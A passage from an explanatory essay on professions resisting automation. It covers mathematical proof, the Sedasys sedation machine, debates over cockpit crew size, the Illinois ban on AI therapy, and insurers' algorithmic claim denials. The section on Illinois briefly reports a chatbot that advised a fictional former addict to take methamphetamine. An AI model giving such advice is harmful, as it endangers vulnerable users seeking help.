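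Knowing why a theorem holds has practical value because a mathematician can often adapt the argument to a new problem or see which assumption matters. The Leiden Declaration adds that experts need this understanding to use mathematics well and to pose significant new questions. Someone who only relies on the theorem, such as a programmer whose algorithm depends on it, does not need a readable proof.

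Mathematicians stressed the importance of understanding before machines took over proving. William Thurston, a Fields medallist, argued in a well-known 1994 essay that the purpose of mathematics was to advance human understanding and that counting theorems missed this. The threat from machines may have made this value more convenient to emphasise, as one might also suspect of the AMA's current emphasis on human connection.

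The Clay Mathematics Institute has kept a place for human judgment in awarding its $1 million prize for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis. A Lean certificate can confirm in a day that a proof is correct, but the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), issued on 4 December, called the announcement historic but said that the rules concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

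In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, argued that the profession should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining results, refereeing them and finding the right proof to replace the first one. This would give people work that machine certification doesn't do, though AI may well become good at explaining too. Universities and funders would also have to pay for work that has usually counted for much less than a new theorem when a mathematician applies for a job.

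## Campaigns to keep a person in the role in anesthesia, cockpits and therapy

Unlike the checks on the Riemann proof, a sedation that went wrong or a flight that crashed cannot be rerun. Anesthesiologists, pilots and therapists have all campaigned to keep a person in the role. American anesthesiologists opposed a sedation machine that its maker withdrew in 2016. Airline pilots lost a dispute in 1981 over keeping a third crew member in the cockpit, but so far they are winning one over keeping the second. In 2025 social workers helped Illinois pass a law against AI therapy.

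### A machine that gave propofol

Patients usually receive sedation for a colonoscopy or stomach endoscopy. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes two common ways to provide it. A nurse can give a benzodiazepine and an opioid under the gastroenterologist's direction, or an anesthesiologist or nurse anesthetist can give propofol, which wears off faster. But propofol can stop a patient's breathing, and its label restricts it to people trained in general anesthesia. Johnson & Johnson designed a machine called Sedasys to let a gastroenterologist's team give propofol without anyone with that training at the bedside.

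A clinician entered a dose rate. Sedasys calculated a first dose from the patient's weight, delivered it over three minutes and then kept the drug flowing. It tracked oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure, and used a sound or vibration to prompt the patient to squeeze a handset. If oxygen began to fall, the machine paused the drug and resumed at a lower rate. If breathing stopped, it shut off the drug until a clinician restarted it.

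The American Society of Anesthesiologists told the FDA that Sedasys, Johnson & Johnson's computer-assisted anesthesia device, lacked safety data and was limited in what it could measure, according to Becker's ASC's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*. Anesthesiologists also lobbied against the device and described putting someone to sleep as an art, according to a Washington Post story relayed in New Pittsburgh Courier's *Healthcare innovation threatens anesthesiologists* (2015). Johnson & Johnson replied that Sedasys might be safer than a person because it relied on vital signs rather than a hunch.

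An FDA advisory panel voted 8–2 in May 2009 to recommend approving Johnson & Johnson's Sedasys sedation system, as The Pink Sheet's *J&J Appeals FDA "Not-Approvable" Letter For Sedasys Sedation System* reports, but the agency rejected it in 2010. According to Becker's ASC's *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative*, the FDA wanted data from a trial with anesthesiologists in the control group, and the company said the agency had never mentioned this before the rejection. Europe and Canada approved Sedasys in May 2010, and the FDA approved it in 2013.

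The company's main trial compared Sedasys with sedation by nurses. Colonoscopy patients on the machine lost less oxygen and recovered faster, but patients on the machine also became more deeply sedated than intended more often. The trial was decent evidence for a clinic choosing between Sedasys and a nurse with older drugs, but it did not show that the machine was as safe as an anesthesiologist, which was the comparison the profession cared about.

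### The conditions and the cost

The FDA's approval covered only two procedures, and only in adults who were healthy or had mild illness. One trained member of the team had to watch the sedation and do nothing else. An anesthesia professional also had to be on site, ready to respond to an emergency, which was the most expensive condition.

Johnson & Johnson could get that last condition removed if two follow-up studies went well. In a study of 866 patients, one confirmed failure by staff to respond to an alarm would keep the condition in place. A second study, of 7,430 patients, had to show that anesthesia professionals needed to rescue no more than one patient in 1,000, and two rescues would be enough to fail it. If the true rate was one in 5,000, five times better than the target, the study would average about 1.5 rescues, and the machine would still have about a 44% chance of failing.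 The anesthesiologists' society set up a committee to review the restrictions and planned to meet the company about supervision, training and the follow-up studies, according to Becker's ASC's *ASA Launches Response to FDA's Approval of SEDASYS Sedation System*.

Sedasys was meant to save money because anesthesiologists are expensive. The New Pittsburgh Courier gives their median salary at the time as $277,000, or nearly $140 an hour over a 2,000-hour year. A hospital could still save something if one anesthesiologist stood by for several rooms. Small clinics with no anesthesiologist had the most to gain from using propofol without one, but they could not use the machine unless they brought one in. For a clinic that already relied on nurses and older drugs, Sedasys would add the cost of the device and its disposable parts. Anesthesiologists also usually bill the insurer separately, so much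 of any saving would go to the insurer while the clinic paid for the machine.

Sedasys went on sale in October 2014, and Johnson & Johnson withdrew it in March 2016. AORN's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System* reports that only a handful of facilities had used it, and that a spokesperson said the company wanted to concentrate on other devices. *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system*, from Becker's ASC, mentions poor sales, a wider restructuring and "tremendous pushback from anesthesiologists". *Case study*, from the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, gives lack of market demand as the root cause, and includes under that heading both the society's opposition and the small number of procedures the machine could be used for.

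These causes are hard to separate, because the on-site condition depressed sales and the profession had argued for caution. But the FDA had its own reason for the condition, the episodes of over-deep sedation, and might well have imposed it without any lobbying. The machine's limits would have hurt it even in a friendlier market, since, unlike an anesthesiologist, it could not manage a blocked airway, sicker patients or a procedure that needed deep sedation. Professional resistance probably hurt Sedasys further, but it is unlikely to have made a more capable product fail. Because Sedasys followed fixed dosing rules, its record is a poor guide to what a current AI system could do.

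### The third seat in the cockpit

Many early jet airliners carried a captain, a copilot and a flight engineer, who watched the engines, fuel and electrical systems. As automation took over much of that monitoring, manufacturers designed cockpits for two pilots. In August 1980 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified one of these aircraft, the DC-9-80. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest American pilots' union, objected, and the dispute nearly led to a walkout. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reports that an agreement to appoint a presidential task force averted it.

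President Reagan gave the task force 120 days. John McLucas chaired it, and the other members were Fred Drinkwater of NASA and Howard Leaf, an Air Force general. They held ten days of hearings, rode in cockpits and had independent experts review the evidence. In their *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981), they concluded unanimously that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that a third "would not be justified in the interest of safety". They expected the same to hold for the Boeing 757 and 767, which were still in development.

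ALPA and the flight engineers' union argued that a third person in the cockpit could help watch for other aircraft in crowded skies, relieve the pilots when work piled up and provide some backup if one of them fell ill. They also thought manufacturers exaggerated how reliable automation was. Airlines, manufacturers and some pilots replied that a third person with little to do would get bored and distract the others.

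The unions had some evidence from a 1969 study by ALPA and United Airlines, in which the third crew member on a Boeing 737 spotted significantly more traffic and missed procedures than either pilot did. But the task force gave most weight to accidents, and two-person jets had been flying in the United States since the mid-1960s. By 1980 they accounted for about 42% of scheduled departures. That year, airlines made more than four million passenger flights, roughly 1.7 million of them with two-person crews, and none had a fatal accident. Because three-person flights had no fatal accidents either, that year alone can't show which crew was better, but it does show that any extra danger from removing the engineer was very small.

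Pilots were divided. The union at American Airlines took a position between the two sides, and McLucas and colleagues noticed that pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to. McLucas and colleagues also rejected the idea that the dispute was only about money, writing that pilots had no interest in bankrupting their employers and airlines had no interest in crashes. This is fair, but it doesn't rule out the mix of sincerity and self-interest that Friedman saw in physicians.

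ALPA had delayed the move to two-person crews at some airlines. Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner* reports that United received its first 737 in 1968 and had to fly the type with three-person crews until 1981, although the FAA had certified it for two. Eastern Air Lines agreed under union pressure to keep the flight engineer on the 757 as well. ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard* describes the third crew member as a safeguard that the union gave up only after tests had proved two-person crews safe. That account is generous to the union, since the dispute ended with a decision against it. But the task force also recommended some of what the union wanted, including collision-avoidance systems, more line pilots in the certification process and fewer distractions in the cockpit.

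### One pilot in cruise

The current dispute concerns "extended minimum-crew operations", in which one pilot would fly a large airliner during parts of the cruise while the other rested. Manufacturers are developing the technology, and some airlines support it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains that European rules require two pilots at their stations on every jet airliner. These operations therefore cannot start without a change in the law.

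EASA had been studying such a change since 2021. It commissioned research that included workshops, surveys and simulator experiments, and Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assessed the risks in their *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs*. EASA concluded that the research could not sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot in cruise was as safe as two with current cockpits. A lone pilot would need to use the toilet, and might grow drowsy or fall ill without anyone noticing. Nobody would cross-check that pilot's actions, and a colleague woken in an emergency would be groggy for the first few minutes.

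This finding does not show that single-pilot flight is dangerous. EASA also left open a route to single-pilot flight through what it calls a "smart cockpit", which would reduce workload and detect an incapacitated pilot. Airlines would first use the technology with two pilots, and data from those flights could then support a case for flying with one. The agency had already moved its target for a decision from 2027 to 2030, according to *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025). AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that pilots' unions welcomed the pause.

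The unions want more than a pause. The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) told the assembly of the UN's aviation body that automation can help two pilots but cannot replace one of them. It also doubted that anyone could ever manage the new risks of removing a pilot. EASA's finding supports the federation's claim about current aircraft, but not its doubt about all future ones.

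In May 2026 EASA restored its recommendation that airlines keep two authorised people in the cockpit throughout a flight, even when one pilot goes to the toilet (*Minimum Cockpit Occupancy*, 2026). The agency had first recommended this in 2015, after a Germanwings copilot locked the captain out and flew an airliner into a mountain, but in 2016 it let airlines decide for themselves. It restored the recommendation partly because a pilot left alone had more recently become incapacitated. The recommendation supports the unions' argument about a lone pilot falling ill more than their argument for a second pilot's judgment, because the other person may be a flight attendant whose job is to open the door and raise the alarm.

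Pilot fatigue can be used to argue for or against leaving one pilot alone at the controls during the cruise. In a survey of 7,200 pilots for the European Cockpit Association, a pilots' group, 76% said they had briefly fallen asleep on duty in the previous month (The Brussels Times' *Three-quarters of European pilots report cockpit microsleeps, survey finds* (2026)). Tired pilots may have been more likely to answer. If the figure is roughly right, a lone pilot would sometimes fall asleep, leaving nobody awake at the controls. But the second pilot is probably also a less reliable backup than passengers assume, and manufacturers could argue that proper rest during the cruise would leave both pilots fresher for landing.

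In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the pilots' campaign, which ALPA and IFALPA lead. The ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* lists cabin crew, ground staff, engineers and air traffic controllers among the workers the federation brings to the campaign. The federation says it supports AI that helps a two-pilot crew but not AI that replaces one of the pilots, much as the AMA prefers "augmented" intelligence. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that EASA is moving towards specific requirements for AI in aviation and that developers showed the agency cockpit systems in Cologne in September.

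### Illinois and AI therapy

Chatbots, unlike passenger aircraft, did not need a regulator's approval before people began telling them about their depression, so therapists needed a new law to keep a person in the role. Both chambers of the Illinois legislature passed one unanimously, and it took effect when Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 1 August 2025.

IDFPR's *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), a press release from the state's licensing department, credits the department, legislators and the Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers for the law. It says the law will protect patients from unqualified AI products "while also protecting the jobs" of the state's behavioural health providers. Officials rarely give these two explanations of licensing together so openly. The chapter's head of legislative affairs called the law a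 win for "public protection and professional integrity".

The press release offers thin evidence of harm. Its main example is a chatbot that advised a fictional former addict to take a little methamphetamine. The answer is appalling, but one answer to an invented patient doesn't show how often such systems fail or how they compare with having no therapist. On the other hand, Dartmouth researchers had reported in March 2025 that people who used a chatbot called Therabot improved more than people on a waiting list, though staff monitored the conversations and a waiting list is an easy comparison to beat.

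The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping notes, and for analysing anonymised data if they review the results. They need a client's written consent to record or transcribe a session for an AI tool. AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. It may not make therapeutic decisions on its own, detect a client's emotions or communicate with a client therapeutically.

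The ban on communication is stricter than anything the AMA has adopted, because it applies even if a therapist reads every message before the client does. It also has no exception for a system that proves safe. Like the objection to DoNotPay's courtroom plan, the ban is based on who provides the service rather than how well it works. The Act's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so its limits on how professionals use AI don't appear to bind psychiatrists.

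The licensing department can investigate violations and, after a hearing, impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. Journalists do not appear to have reported any penalty by late 2026, though the department could have settled cases quietly. The Act is easiest to enforce against a clinic that replaces its counsellors with AI or a company that advertises an AI therapist. It exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, and the maker of a general chatbot can say that it never offered any. People in Illinois can therefore have much the same conversation with a general chatbot as with a banned product, with no therapist involved.

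Nevada and Utah also passed AI therapy laws in 2025, and Colorado, Maine and Tennessee followed in 2026, according to The Professions Cloud's *State AI Therapy Laws in 2026* (2026). Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, adds Rhode Island and Vermont to the states with bans but leaves out Utah, which regulates mental-health chatbots without banning them. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, counts 12 laws in 11 states on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. These laws require the chatbots to disclose that they are AI and refer users in crisis to help. They apply to the general conversations that the Illinois Act mostly doesn't cover, but they don't reserve any work for therapists.

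Pennsylvania instead used its existing licensing law to sue over characters on Character.AI, a site where people chat with AI personas. The characters had presented themselves as psychiatrists, and the state alleged unlicensed medical practice, according to *Pennsylvania Just Sued a Chatbot for Practicing Medicine Without a License* (Ruttenberg, 2026). A state that wins such a case can stop a chatbot from posing as a doctor without deciding whether AI may ever provide therapy.

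### Why some campaigns won

| Dispute | Rule when the dispute began | Evidence that the change was safe | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight engineer | The FAA had approved two-person crews | About 15 years of two-person jet flights | Unions delayed the change, then lost |
| Second pilot in cruise | EU law required two pilots | Simulators and studies, but no passenger service on large jets | EASA expects no decision before 2030 |
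| Sedasys | The FDA had to approve the machine | A trial against nurses, not anesthesiologists | The FDA approved it with conditions, and the maker withdrew it |
| AI therapy in Illinois | No law dealt specifically with AI | A few trials, mostly short | The state banned it, but general chatbots remain available |

The side that had to prove its case usually lost. In 1981 the unions had to show that a third crew member made flying safer, because the FAA had already approved two-person crews. Today manufacturers have to show that one pilot is as safe as two. The evidence is so uncertain that either claim would be hard to prove. A profession therefore has a large advantage when a regulator must approve a change in advance. Utah's medical board lacked that advantage when it failed to stop AI prescriptions.

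Such a rule also keeps the missing evidence from accumulating. Airlines could point to 15 years of two-person flights only because regulators had allowed them, and no airline can build a similar record with one pilot while the law requires two. EASA's plan to test new technology with both pilots on board would partly solve this problem by showing how often the system misses a sleeping pilot, at little extra risk to passengers. The Illinois Act has no comparable provision. Researchers elsewhere may show that a chatbot treats depression well, but therapists in Illinois could use it only if the legislature changed the law.

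Fear of a visible catastrophe helps pilots more than it helps anesthesiologists. A crash can kill hundreds of people and lead the news for weeks, while a death under sedation usually becomes one hospital's malpractice case. But passengers feared crashes in 1981 too, and the unions lost. Fear of a disaster seems to raise the standard of proof, but it no longer helped the unions much once the airlines had a long record of safe flights.

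Unity probably mattered less than the evidence, but it helped. In 1981 the airlines could cite pilots who preferred two-person crews, whereas the campaign to keep two pilots now has support from across the aviation workforce. Anesthesiologists were less united than their society's lobbying suggests. An international society of specialists in anesthetic drugs had developed the training programme for Sedasys. The gastroenterologists who would have used Sedasys had no reason to defend anesthesiologists' jobs, and those in the trial were more satisfied with it than with the older drugs. In Illinois, the licensing department supported the social workers, and no legislator voted against them.

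The cost of keeping a human in the role explains how long a campaign's win lasts better than it explains which campaigns win. Suppose a second pilot costs an airline $300 an hour on a flight with 150 passengers. Each passenger pays $2 an hour for the backup, and few would give it up to save that much. A therapist's client may pay $150 an hour and can talk to a chatbot for free. Passengers also can't choose a cheaper flight with one pilot while the law forbids it. The pilots' campaign has therefore fully blocked the practice for now, even if only until the technology improves. The therapists won a permanent ban, but it mainly blocks automation inside their own profession, and anyone who can't afford a therapist can still use a chatbot.

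## Insurers' algorithms against the treating clinician

Illinois can stop a company from offering AI therapy because the state licenses therapy. An insurer that overrules a clinician is formally doing no licensed work, because it decides only whether to pay. The clinician's recommendation stands, and the patient is free to buy the care. Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, took this position when it told the news organisation ProPublica that its reviews happen after treatment and do not lead to "any denials of care". This fairly describes a dispute over a $350 blood test that the patient has already had, but it is much less convincing when a nursing home resident has to leave because the payments stop.

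A denial usually follows the same path. The clinician asks the insurer to approve treatment in advance, which is called prior authorization, or sends a bill afterwards. Software compares the request with the insurer's rules or with data on past patients, then approves it or flags it. A nurse may then review the flagged request. Many states require a physician to review a claim before an insurer refuses it as medically unnecessary, so a doctor who works for the insurer, called a medical director, signs the denial. The patient can appeal to the insurer and then, in most plans, to an outside reviewer.

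A medical director's signature on a denial lets the insurer present it as one physician disagreeing with another. How much weight the signature deserves depends on what the director looked at before signing.

### Cigna's list

Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", is more than a decade old and very simple by current standards. It lists tests and treatments, along with the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay for them. Software flags claims that don't match the list. ProPublica reported in 2023, from internal documents and interviews with former employees, that Cigna's doctors then rejected the flagged claims in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

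At about 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for two months. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed PxDx, said that claims had often cost more to review than to pay, so Cigna had paid them. The PxDx list made it worthwhile to refuse such claims. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce about 17,800 new denials a year and save $2.4 million, and it added the test. It expected patients to appeal only 5% of PxDx denials.

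Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, was one of the few who did. His doctor had suspected a vitamin D deficiency and a blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, a requirement that no patient could meet when being tested for the first time. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. A human reviewer made the most obvious mistake in this case, so putting a doctor in charge does not guarantee a sensible decision.

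Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine claims and called it "incorrect" to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. Cigna (2025) denies in a court filing that PxDx is an "algorithm". A matching list could well speed up some payments and also produce bulk denials, but the company declined to explain the figures on its doctors' scorecards.

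Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed part of the case. According to Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed*, the claims for unpaid benefits failed because the patients had not identified specific plan terms entitling them to payment. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition survived because Cigna's own terms called for a doctor to evaluate the need for care. In August 2026, the two sides were still gathering evidence and asked for more time in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The court has not yet decided whether signing denials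 in batches counts as a doctor's evaluation.

### Predicting when a patient should go home

PxDx mostly affected cheap tests, but another tool, nH Predict, affects stays in skilled nursing facilities, where people recover after leaving hospital. It belongs to naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. UnitedHealth uses it for members of its Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide Medicare benefits. The tool compares a patient with about six million earlier ones and estimates how many days of care the patient should need (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*).

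Gene Lokken broke his leg and ankle in 2022, when he was 91. According to Potter, UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate leads a proposed class action filed in November 2023. In the parties' *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), the plaintiffs allege that nH Predict is the main factor in how much care a patient gets and that UnitedHealth makes its nurses and physicians follow the prediction exactly.

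UnitedHealth Group denies this. Its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a tool for planning care. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve coverage but cannot deny it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 medical directors, all licensed physicians, who review the patient's clinical information and decide.

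Both accounts could be partly true. Potter, a critic of the industry, cites internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and says staff who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. A coordinator with this target would have a strong reason to refer patients for possible denial as the predicted end of the stay approached. A physician could then sign every denial while the software largely determined which patients the physician considered and when.

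A Senate investigation cited in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using the contractor naviHealth and the software nH Predict. Because UnitedHealth introduced the two together, the increase does not show how much the software contributed.

In February 2025 the court dismissed five of the seven claims against UnitedHealth. The remaining two concern its contracts and depend on whether it kept to its statement that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the tool's purpose, on how it evaluated and paid its coordinators, and on its internal AI review board. The company can withhold the source code, the data and the medical guidelines behind the predictions, so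 the plaintiffs may learn how staff used the tool without being able to test it.

In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. These dates may be pushed back, because in September the judge let UnitedHealth amend its answer and asked both sides to propose a new schedule (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026). UnitedHealth repeated its denials in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (UnitedHealth Group, 2026). Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

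The lawsuits against Cigna and UnitedHealth both rely heavily on promises in the insurers' own documents. If the patients win, an insurer could respond by having its doctors read the files or, as far as regulators allow, by promising less.

### What a reversal rate can show

The Lokken complaint alleges that patients who appealed nH Predict denials won about 90% of the time, and people online have turned this into a "90% error rate". But the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, which is 0.18% of all denials. Nobody has rechecked the 99,800 denials that weren't appealed, so on these figures the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

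Medicare Advantage as a whole has the same problem in a less extreme form. Potter reports that its plans denied 3.2 million prior authorization requests in 2023, that patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and that more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. Very different error rates could produce these results.

Suppose 150 of every 1,000 denials are wrong. If 100 of those 150 patients appeal, along with 20 of the 850 whom the insurer rightly refused, and every appeal is decided correctly, patients win 100 of 120 appeals, or 83%, even though only 15% of denials are wrong. Now suppose 833 of the 1,000 denials are wrong and every patient is equally likely to appeal. At a 12% appeal rate, about 100 wrongly refused patients and 20 rightly refused ones appeal, and patients again win 83% of appeals, which now matches the share of denials that are wrong.

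The truth is probably closer to the first case, since people with clear evidence and a helpful doctor have more reason to appeal. But some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal, or die first. A reversal also doesn't always mean the first decision was careless, because the clinician may have added a missing record. And an insurer can uphold a bad denial, as Cigna did with van Terheyden's. To estimate the error rate, a regulator could have independent physicians review a random sample of all denials, including those nobody appealed.

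The reversals are still serious in themselves. At these rates, Medicare Advantage plans reversed more than 300,000 denials from a single year, and in each case a patient had to fight or wait for care the plan eventually agreed to cover.

### Rules on who must review a denial

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI, algorithms and other software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. That wording would probably cover PxDx even if PxDx is not an algorithm. Texas followed in 2025 with SB 815, which bars insurers from using AI to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination" (quoted in Pierce). If the ban on partial use covers software that picks out claims for a doctor to reject, it is stricter than a rule that only requires a doctor's signature.

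In 2023, CMS adopted a federal rule for Medicare Advantage plans that requires them to consider each patient's circumstances. A plan may therefore use a prediction based on similar patients, but may not end a nursing-home stay on that basis alone. UnitedHealth points out in its memorandum that, in the same rulemaking, CMS called tools for reviewing the use of care important for reducing inappropriate treatment.

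At the June 2026 meeting where it set conditions for clinical AI, the AMA also opposed using autonomous or semiautonomous AI as a substitute for a physician's review of coverage. According to Henry, the AMA will lobby for laws requiring insurers to give the patient and the physician the clinical logic, sources and version history of any tool behind a denial.

| Rule | What counts as adequate review | How anyone could check |
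|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | A physician or other competent licensed professional decides, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history | State regulators can inspect the software |
| Texas SB 815 | A qualified person makes the decision, with no part left to AI | The state insurance department can audit insurers' use of AI |
| Medicare Advantage rule | The plan considers the individual's circumstances, and a physician or other suitable professional reviews a denial | CMS can audit plans |
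| AMA policy (not binding) | A physician with appropriate expertise reviews the decision | Audits of the tool at least yearly and after major changes, plus disclosure to patient and physician |

None of these rules sets a minimum time for a review or a maximum number of cases per reviewer. A medical director who skims a summary for ten seconds could claim to have considered the patient's history, and inspecting the software would not disprove it. Regulators would learn more from records of which documents each reviewer opened, for how long, and how often the reviewer disagreed with the software. New Jersey already expects its engineers to keep records of their supervision. Some insurers may have much of this information, since ProPublica found the 1.2-second average in Cigna's internal documents.

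The AMA's disclosure rule would help in a different way, because it doesn't depend on how carefully the reviewer worked. If Cigna had sent van Terheyden its criteria for vitamin D tests, he could have challenged the one that made no sense without waiting for a second refusal.

The AMA says insurers' doctors must review the decision, while its own members who use AI generally need only be able to intervene. The difference is partly justified, because the insurer's doctor has never met the patient and works for a company that saves money by refusing coverage. But treating physicians can have a financial interest too, since many earn more when they provide more care.

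State laws also leave out many patients. Federal law overrides much state regulation of Medicare Advantage, which is why several of the claims against UnitedHealth failed. State insurance rules generally do not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves.

### Medicare pays companies to find waste

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has rarely required approval in advance. Potter reports fewer than 400,000 prior authorization reviews in 2023, compared with nearly 50 million in Medicare Advantage. In January 2026 CMS began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. One technology company in each state uses AI to help review requests for more than a dozen services, including steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds.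 Axios' *Medicare's prior authorization has doctors on edge* (2025) notes that a provider may skip the request but faces a review after treatment.

The companies earn a share of the savings. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* quotes a finding by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that CMS calculates their pay from requests that "did not result in a paid claim". A clinician must review every denial, poor quality scores reduce a company's pay, and the company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal. This last safeguard works only when patients appeal. If patients appealed and won at the 2023 rates for Medicare Advantage, they would overturn about one denial in ten, and the company would keep its share of the savings on the other nine.

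The launch went badly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records of the programme. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages of records that show widespread delays and denials and include reports of harm to patients. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) reports 5,944 denials and an 83-day wait. The number of denials is hard to interpret without the number of requests, but an 83-day wait is hard to defend in a programme meant to give an initial answer in about three days.

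Hanson reports that letters released in October show CMS itself challenged four of the six companies early in the year. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. The Arizona company had sent no decision letters, and Ohio's online portal had still not opened a month after it was due. CMS also questioned patterns of denials in Washington. The New Jersey company took responsibility and said it had fixed most causes of its backlog, while the Arizona company blamed technical problems and a late start. These are mostly administrative failures, and they don't show whether the AI gave bad medical advice.

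Physicians object to both the delays and the financial incentive. In *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), doctors and patients described the WISeR trial as "horrendous". An April survey of 16 Washington hospitals found that procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved. Before WISeR began, 61% of physicians in a 2025 AMA survey were already worried about insurers' AI, according to TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth*.

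WISeR reduced use of the services it targeted. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, summarises a study of the program's first six months by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett. Steroid injections into the spine fell by 7% in the six states but rose by 14% elsewhere. Other targeted services fell by 22% in those states and 4% elsewhere. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but then left out did not change significantly, which is good evidence that the reviews caused the drop. The data also covered patients outside Medicare, so the effect on Medicare patients may have been larger.

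Neprash and Barnett could not tell whether the procedures that were not done would have been wasteful. The effect also faded in the second quarter. If approval took several weeks, some of the early drop may have come from patients having the procedure later. Doctors may also have learned what to write on the approval forms.

WISeR's future is uncertain. In May the GAO found that CMS had effectively transferred payment decisions to the companies and should have submitted the programme to Congress before it took effect. In July the Senate voted 50–46 against taking up a repeal, but a House committee had approved a ban on funding the programme. The temporary spending law that keeps WISeR running expires on 11 December 2026.

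### The case for these tools

Someone has to refuse unnecessary care, and Arrow saw that once insurance pays, neither the patient nor the treating physician has much financial reason to do so. Yaver (2026) opposes WISeR in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* but acknowledges the argument that traditional Medicare's payment for each service can encourage overuse. CMS cites an estimate that waste accounts for about 25% of American health spending. A sceptical payer should have stopped spending on computer-aided detection in mammography, for example. Unnecessary treatment can also injure patients, since even a routine spinal injection carries some risk.

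AI could make these reviews better as well as cheaper. PxDx compared two codes because it cost too much to have a doctor read the file. Current models can read a whole file quickly and cheaply, and one might have found that van Terheyden's test had confirmed his doctor's suspicion. Such a review would examine the individual case more closely than a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim. *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* (Raza, Gerke and colleagues, 2026) accepts that faster review could give patients quicker access to care, but also warns of reports that insurers' algorithms have denied it inappropriately. Laws that require a person only for denials leave insurers free to automate approvals, where a mistake usually wastes money rather than harming someone's health.

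Software also applies the same criteria to every patient, whereas two medical directors may disagree about the same file. This consistency is valuable only if the criteria are good. A bad rule about vitamin D would affect everyone taking a first test, though an auditor could find and correct it more easily than thousands of separate misjudgments.

These advantages don't depend on paying reviewers a share of what they deny. Medicare reimburses its regional contractors for the cost of their reviews whether they approve or deny. CMS could pay the WISeR companies the same way and still use their software.

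## Employers' algorithms and the employed professional

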